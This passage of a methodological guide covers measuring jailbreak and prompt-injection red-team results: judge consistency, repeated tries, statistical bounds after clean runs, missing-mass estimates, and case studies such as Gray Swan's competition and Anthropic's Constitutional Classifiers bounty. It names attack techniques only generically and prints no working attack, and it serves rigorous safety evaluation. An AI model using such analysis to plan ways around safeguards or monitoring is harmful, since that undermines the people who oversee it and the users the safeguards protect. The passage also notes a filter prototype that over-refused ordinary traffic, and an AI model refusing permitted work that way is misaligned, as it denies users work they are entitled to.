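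Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting an attack as successful only if it passes k checks in a row. They tested four automated jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts. This suggests that the repeated checks judged the same responses again. If the target had written a new response each time, some attacks would presumably have failed even with a consistent judge. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how inconsistent the judge was, and the attacks may be more or less reliable than that. Dziemian and colleagues give better evidence about the attacks, since they reran attacks and many failed the second time.

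Repeated checks also help during a search. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only attacks that had passed ten checks instead of one, the success rate under the strict count rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. However, the sets were small, with only ten prompts in at least one comparison.

A team should set its judge's temperature to zero and spend its repeats on new responses from the target.

### When extrapolation fails

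A forecast is reliable only if later tries resemble the ones already made. SABER's α applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and goals. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, α was 0.16 for the attack ADV-LLM and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1. Making ten times as many tries would leave 69% of the unbroken goals still unbroken with ADV-LLM, but only 10% with Jailbreak-R1. A forecast for one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another. Similarly, CAISI's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time, and no curve fitted to them could have predicted that tailored attacks would reach 81%.

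The curve can have the wrong shape even for the same attack. A Beta distribution assumes that every goal breaks eventually, but in practice some may never break, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of unbreakable goals to the model, so that the curve levels off below 100%. In their own tests, the plain Beta distribution fitted the data in 9 of 12 cases, and the predictions were more often too low than too high.

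Results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that predictions from a few attempts can also overestimate the success rate of many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures predicts about 85% for 100 attempts.

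Attackers who learn between tries violate the assumption that each try on a goal has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks for this reason, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt. The team can measure an adaptive attacker only by running the attacker's search.

Defences can also react to failed attempts. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and each failed try has a 2% chance of getting the attacker's account blocked. The chance of success within 100 tries is then about 32%, compared with 63% without blocking, and more tries can never raise it above 34%. *LaCache* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks on systems that store answers and reuse them for similar requests. One attack needed about 164 attempts for a 50% chance of success, enough to make the attacker much more visible to ordinary monitoring. But an attacker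 with many accounts can get around a block, so the threat model should state how many accounts the attacker has. The team should also run some trials with the monitoring switched on.

### A two-stage plan for 200 trials

A team that has decided to measure Success@20 on ten goals needs all 200 trials for that. If it instead wants to measure an average rate and find out whether retries matter, it can split the trials into two stages.

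In stage one, the team draws 120 attacks at random and runs each once. If the true average is 5%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 attacks.

Stage two uses 30 trials to rerun six of the successful attacks five times each, choosing them at random if there are more than six. It uses the other 50 trials to rerun ten randomly chosen failures five times each. If there are fewer than six successes, it uses the spare trials to rerun more of the failures.

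Suppose stage one produces six successes, or 5%. The results of stage two will depend on how the attacks behave:

| How the attacks behave | Expected successes in 30 reruns of successful attacks | Expected successes in 50 reruns of failed attacks | Chance that a random attack works within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 5% of the time | 1.5 | 2.5 | 64% |
| One in ten works half the time | 15 | 1.3 | 10% |
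| One in 20 always works | 30 | 0 | 5% |

The reruns of successful attacks separate these cases clearly. The average rate should come from stage one alone, because stage two deliberately overrepresents successful attacks. The team should judge how reliable the successful attacks are from the reruns alone, to avoid the winner's curse.

The team can also estimate the chance that a random attack works within six tries. In stage one, 5% of attacks worked on the first try. If one of the ten failed attacks that the team reruns works at least once, the estimate is 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%. The standard error is about 9 points, so the estimate is only a rough guide to whether a larger test is worthwhile.

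The plan can miss a success rate that grows slowly with repeated tries. Suppose 4% of attacks always work and each of the others works 1% of the time. The one-shot rate is still about 5%, but the chance that a random attack works within 100 tries is 65%. The 50 reruns of failed attacks would all fail 61% of the time, and the results would then look like those in the last row of the table. If the expected attacker can make hundreds of tries, the team needs a larger budget, and it should spend most of the extra trials on attacks that have not yet worked.

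## What can be claimed about attacks that were not run

Suppose the team draws 200 of its 40,000 combinations at random, runs each one once, and none succeeds. The team can't tell whether any particular one of the other 39,800 would work, but it can estimate an upper limit on how many would, because if many worked, at least one of the 200 would probably have succeeded.

### Zero successes in 200 random trials

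By the earlier formula, all 200 trials fail with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰ if the true success rate is p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.49%.

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If the true rate were higher than 1.5%, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time.

But 1.5% of 40,000 is 600, so the clean result is compatible with about 600 working combinations, and an attacker might find any of them. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound falls to 0.1%, or 40 combinations. The team would have to run 38,000 of the 40,000 to rule out even one working combination with 95% confidence.

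The figure of 600 also assumes that a working combination works every time. The bound applies to the average success rate per trial, so if working combinations succeed only one time in ten, there could be about 6,000 of them. The bound also rises if the judge misses real successes, to 1.9% for a judge that misses 23.6% of them, like the one Timm and colleagues built.

If one of the 200 trials succeeds, the bound is 2.35%. The team can't fix the weakness that trial exposed and then report the other 199 as a test with no successes, because those trials ran on the old version.

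### Why the bound fails for hand-picked and adaptive trials

The results from the 200 tested combinations can be extended to the rest only because the 200 were chosen at random. In the earlier example, the team that tested only in English saw no successes, so the formula would have put the overall rate below 1.5% when it was 4.5%. Any hand-picked set can miss weak areas like this.

Two hundred failed attacks by a strong expert may be better evidence of robustness than 200 failed random attacks, because an expert's attacks usually succeed more often. But this relies on a judgement about the expert, and no formula can convert that judgement into the percentage of possible attacks that would fail.

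Adaptive trials aren't independent either. If a search tries 20 successive versions of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 200 trials contain only ten independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, and even that holds only if the search drew its ten ideas at random.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Developers can fix the failures they have seen, so they may care more about those they haven't. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next draw from the same sampling process shows a kind of failure not yet seen.

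The usual estimate comes from wartime codebreaking. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. It is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once.

Suppose 12 of the 200 random trials succeed, so about 6% of random draws make the target fail. The team sorts the successes by technique and finds that five used role play, three slang, two fiction, one dialect and one a fake quotation. Two techniques appear only once, so about 2/200, or 1%, of random draws should succeed through a technique that the team hasn't yet seen work.

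This makes sense because each trial can be checked against the other 199 to see whether its failure would have been new. Only the failures in the dialect trial and the quotation trial would have been, so 2 trials in 200 were surprises.

Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after 199 trials. If p is the chance that a draw shows a given kind of failure, and the sums run over all kinds, then on average

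f₁ / n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The first sum is slightly larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the difference is at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 trials.

A single estimate can be much further off than the average. The same paper gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of kinds: with 95% confidence, the error is at most

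1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

For 200 trials that is 36 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 257,000 trials. Typical errors are much smaller, but an estimate based on two techniques is fragile. If one more technique had appeared once, the estimate would have been 1.5%. If no trial succeeds, the estimate is zero, but the upper bound is still 1.5%.

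The team can get a proper bound on the missing mass by splitting its trials. It lists the kinds of failure in the first 100, then counts how many of the other 100 show a kind that isn't on the list. If none do, the missing mass is below 3% with 95% confidence.

Missing mass doesn't tell the team how many kinds of failure exist, or how many more it would find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, traces the last question to a naturalist who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species a return trip would yield. For a second round no longer than the first, the standard prediction is

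f₁r − f₂r² + f₃r³ − f₄r⁴ + …,

where r is the length of the second round divided by that of the first, and f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For 100 more trials, the example gives 1 − 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03, or about 0.9 new techniques. The formula becomes too erratic for much longer second rounds, and Eriksson notes that distant predictions need an extra assumption about how common the rare kinds are.

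### From species to software bugs

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to fuzzing. Each test input counts as an animal, and its species is what it makes the program do, such as the path it takes through the code. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 50 paths have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 0.005%.

This is useful even when the fuzzer has found no vulnerability. If any vulnerability would count as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it discovers a new species. A red team could do something similar by sorting all the target's responses into kinds, including refusals and partial answers, so that f₁ isn't automatically zero when every attack fails.

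Fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs don't draw inputs independently. Böhme tested the estimates with AFL, a fuzzer of this type, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for long fuzzing campaigns, but it is weak evidence about an adaptive search with 200 trials.

### An upper bound that held half the time

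A fuzzer's missing mass describes what the fuzzer would find next, but a company releasing software wants to know what its users will find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore apply the same formula to beta testing in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*. Each draw is a user who meets a defect. The number of defects met exactly once, divided by the number of draws, estimates the chance that the next draw will involve an unseen defect.

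They call this estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only of its average. In their simulation, a program has 20 equally common bugs:

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 draws, the "upper bound" was too low in 47% of samples. A 95% bound should be too low in at most 5%.

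The 89% in the third row comes almost entirely from samples in which the users had already met all 20 bugs, so the true value was zero and any estimate was high enough. If one bug is still unseen, the true value is 5%, and the estimate reaches 5% only if five other bugs have appeared exactly once, which almost never happens after 100 draws. The bound therefore failed in practically every sample where a bug was still unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate noisy and point to methods for adding a margin of error. A company should use one of these methods before it decides on a release.

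The method also needs a record of every time someone encountered a defect. Public bug archives usually list a defect once, no matter how many people encountered it, so nearly every defect would look rare.

Fixing a defect can expose users to another one hidden behind it, so an estimate made before the fix may be too low afterwards. The paper argues that a hidden defect needs no separate allowance, because it can affect only the users who would have reached the first. But if 10% of users hit a known defect and the developers fix it, up to 10% could then hit a new defect directly behind it, even if the estimated share meeting something new was zero. Removing a chatbot filter that was blocking too much may expose new failures in the same way, so the team needs fresh trials after each change.

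### Checking the bound after every trial

Teams rarely fix the number of trials in advance. They check the results, test a little more and stop when the numbers seem good enough. Each check gives an ordinary 95% bound another chance to be wrong.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version, the team starts with $1 and bets against the claim that at least 10% of draws would show a new kind of failure. Each draw without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.1, and each draw with one multiplies it by 0.1. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If it does reach $20, the team can stop and reject the claim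 with 95% confidence.

This takes 32 draws if nothing new appears, and each new kind of failure adds about 25. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so an early burst of new failures doesn't ruin the whole series.

Li and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures were sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 random sessions to show that the missing mass was below 10%, partly because the true value started at about 15% and fell slowly. In 97.3% of runs, the bound stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions.

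Having an AI judge do the labeling while people checked a random sample of its work cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. This is worthwhile when sessions are cheap and experts are expensive, though both figures far exceed a budget of 200.

The attacks don't all have to be equally likely to be drawn. The team can reweight the draws, as it can with trials chosen by a bandit algorithm, if it knows the probability of each draw and no weight exceeds a fixed limit. It can't do this for hand-picked attacks because their probabilities are unknown.

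### What counts as a draw and what counts as a kind

The estimate of missing mass depends heavily on how the team sorts its failures. These are the same 12 successes in 200 trials under four definitions:

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen | Seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure at all | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Technique | 5 | 2 | 1% |
| Technique and goal category | 9 | 7 | 3.5% |
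| Exact wording | 12 | 12 | 6% |

None of the four definitions is wrong. Under the first, there is only one kind of failure and the team has already seen it, while under the last, every failure is a new kind.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same pattern in data from wearable motion sensors. The share of the data belonging to states with too few examples rose when they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. They note that merging states can only lower this share. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) counts paraphrases as separate items, which has the opposite effect, so it treats its estimates of novelty as upper limits.

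Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't have prevented it, which may be the most useful definition for a developer. Before sorting any results, the team should write down whichever definition it chooses.

The team also has to decide what counts as one draw. If it runs 100 attacks twice each and counts every run as a draw, an attack that always works will appear twice, so f₁ and the estimate will both be zero, however much remains unseen. The draws here are the 100 attacks, not the 200 runs. Eriksson makes a similar point about butterflies. They gather with their own species, so it is more plausible that days of collecting are independent than that single specimens are.

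Finally, missing mass is the chance that the next draw from a particular source shows something new, whether the source is random combinations from the team's list or requests sampled from real traffic. It does not measure the chance that a determined attacker finds something new, because an attacker looks for what others have missed. It also does not account for severity. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

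### What 200 trials would have shown in a large competition

Very large campaigns give some idea of what a small test would miss. In Gray Swan's later agent competition, participants broke all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 trials would produce no successes 37% of the time. The team's upper bound of 1.5% would still be correct. Saying that the model resisted all attacks would be true of the 200 trials, but quite misleading about a model that people broke about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. The team would need about 600 trials for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 8.5%, 200 trials would almost certainly produce at least one.

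Successful attempts are probably less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and in four of the five largest groups of near-identical successes, all the attacks in the group came from a single person. Two hundred attempts by one ordinary participant would therefore be more likely to include no successes than 200 drawn at random from all participants' attempts.

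The low overall rate also doesn't show how many scenarios were vulnerable. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. The other 24 may not be secure either. Opus faced about 320 attempts per scenario on average, and even 320 independent failures would only put the success rate below 0.9%.

The rates also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted about 68,000. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The test conditions affect the rates too. Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which most real attackers couldn't, but they had to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

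### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

When testers adapt their attacks, a company can report how much effort the testers spent instead of a failure rate. Anthropic did this for Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model would.

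The paper gives enough detail to show what the claim covers. The company invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated the hours the testers spent from usage logs and the testers' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but they warn that it may be too high because it relies on self-reports.

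It also reports that nine of the 113 submissions answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks because an attack that works on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

Anthropic then opened a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. It probably used an updated version that refused far fewer harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak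 that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

The two results wouldn't contradict each other even if the systems were the same. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at random, once per 3,700 hours on average. The chance of finding none is 44% in 3,000 hours and 28% in 4,720. Finding none in 3,000 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one per 1,000 hours. The real uncertainty is larger because testers share ideas, so the hours aren't independent.

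Participants in the demonstration had some advantages that real attackers wouldn't have. An automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the filters as attacks came in.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor in which testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours, so finding none doesn't by itself show that the successor resists universal jailbreaks better. The low rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt is stronger evidence of improvement, if the testers were as skilled and tried as hard as the earlier ones.

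### Which claims a test can support

The table runs from the claims that are easiest to defend to those that no test of this kind can support.

| Claim | Design it needs |
|---|---|
| "This attack got a usable phishing email from the chatbot." | One success, confirmed by a person, with the target's version and settings on record |
| "None of these 200 attacks worked." | A record of every attack, and a human check for successes that the judge missed |
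| "The new version resists these attacks better than the old one." | The same attacks, run afresh on both versions, with the judge checked on each |
| "Our search succeeded on 4 of 10 goals within 20 tries." | A fixed limit on tries, with all 20 made on every goal that didn't break earlier |
| "Skilled testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours." | A success criterion set in advance, real incentives, and an account of the testers' access and how the company counted their hours |
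| "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.5% of single tries on our listed combinations succeed." | 200 random draws with no successes, a number of trials fixed in advance, and a judge that misses nothing |
| "The next random draw has less than a 3% chance of showing a new kind of failure." | Random draws, a rule for kinds fixed in advance, and a valid upper bound instead of f₁/n alone |
| "We covered 90% of the attack space." | A complete list of the space, which nobody has; the team can name the share of a stated list that it touched |
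| "Attackers will succeed less than 1.5% of the time." | A random sample of what real attackers will do, including attacks they haven't invented yet |
| "The chatbot can't be jailbroken." | No set of trials can support this |

The claims in the middle of the table need the most care, because small changes in wording make them false. "Fewer than 1.5% of single tries on our listed combinations" easily turns into "fewer than 1.5% of attacks" in a summary.

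### What a report must disclose

Standards bodies offer little specific guidance so far. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing.

A reader can't tell which row of the table a result belongs in without knowing at least the following:

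- the decision that the test was meant to inform, and the estimand
- the threat model, including the attacker's access, knowledge, number of tries and number of accounts
- the target's version, settings, filters and monitoring, the dates of the test, and any changes since
- how often the target refuses harmless requests
- where the attacks came from, the factors and levels the team listed, and what it left out
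- how the team chose each attack, with the odds if it chose at random, and whether earlier results affected later choices
- when and why the team stopped
- the number of goals, attacks, tries per goal and repeats, with the counting rule for success
- trials that the judge couldn't score or that the team excluded
- the success criterion, the judge's error rates and how much people checked
- the rule for sorting failures into kinds, and how often each kind appeared
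- all the trials, hours and computing power spent on developing the attacks, including trials on other models
- the margin of error, and which sources of error it includes

The team can publish all of this without publishing a working attack. It can give the attack texts to an independent reviewer instead.

The main finding from the clean run of 200 might read: "We drew 200 of 40,000 listed combinations at random and ran each once on the current chatbot with its filters on. None produced a usable email, according to a judge that catches about 90% of real successes. With 95% confidence, the average success rate of a single try across the list is below about 1.7%, so more than 600 combinations could still work. We did not test repeated tries, attackers who adapt, or techniques outside the list."
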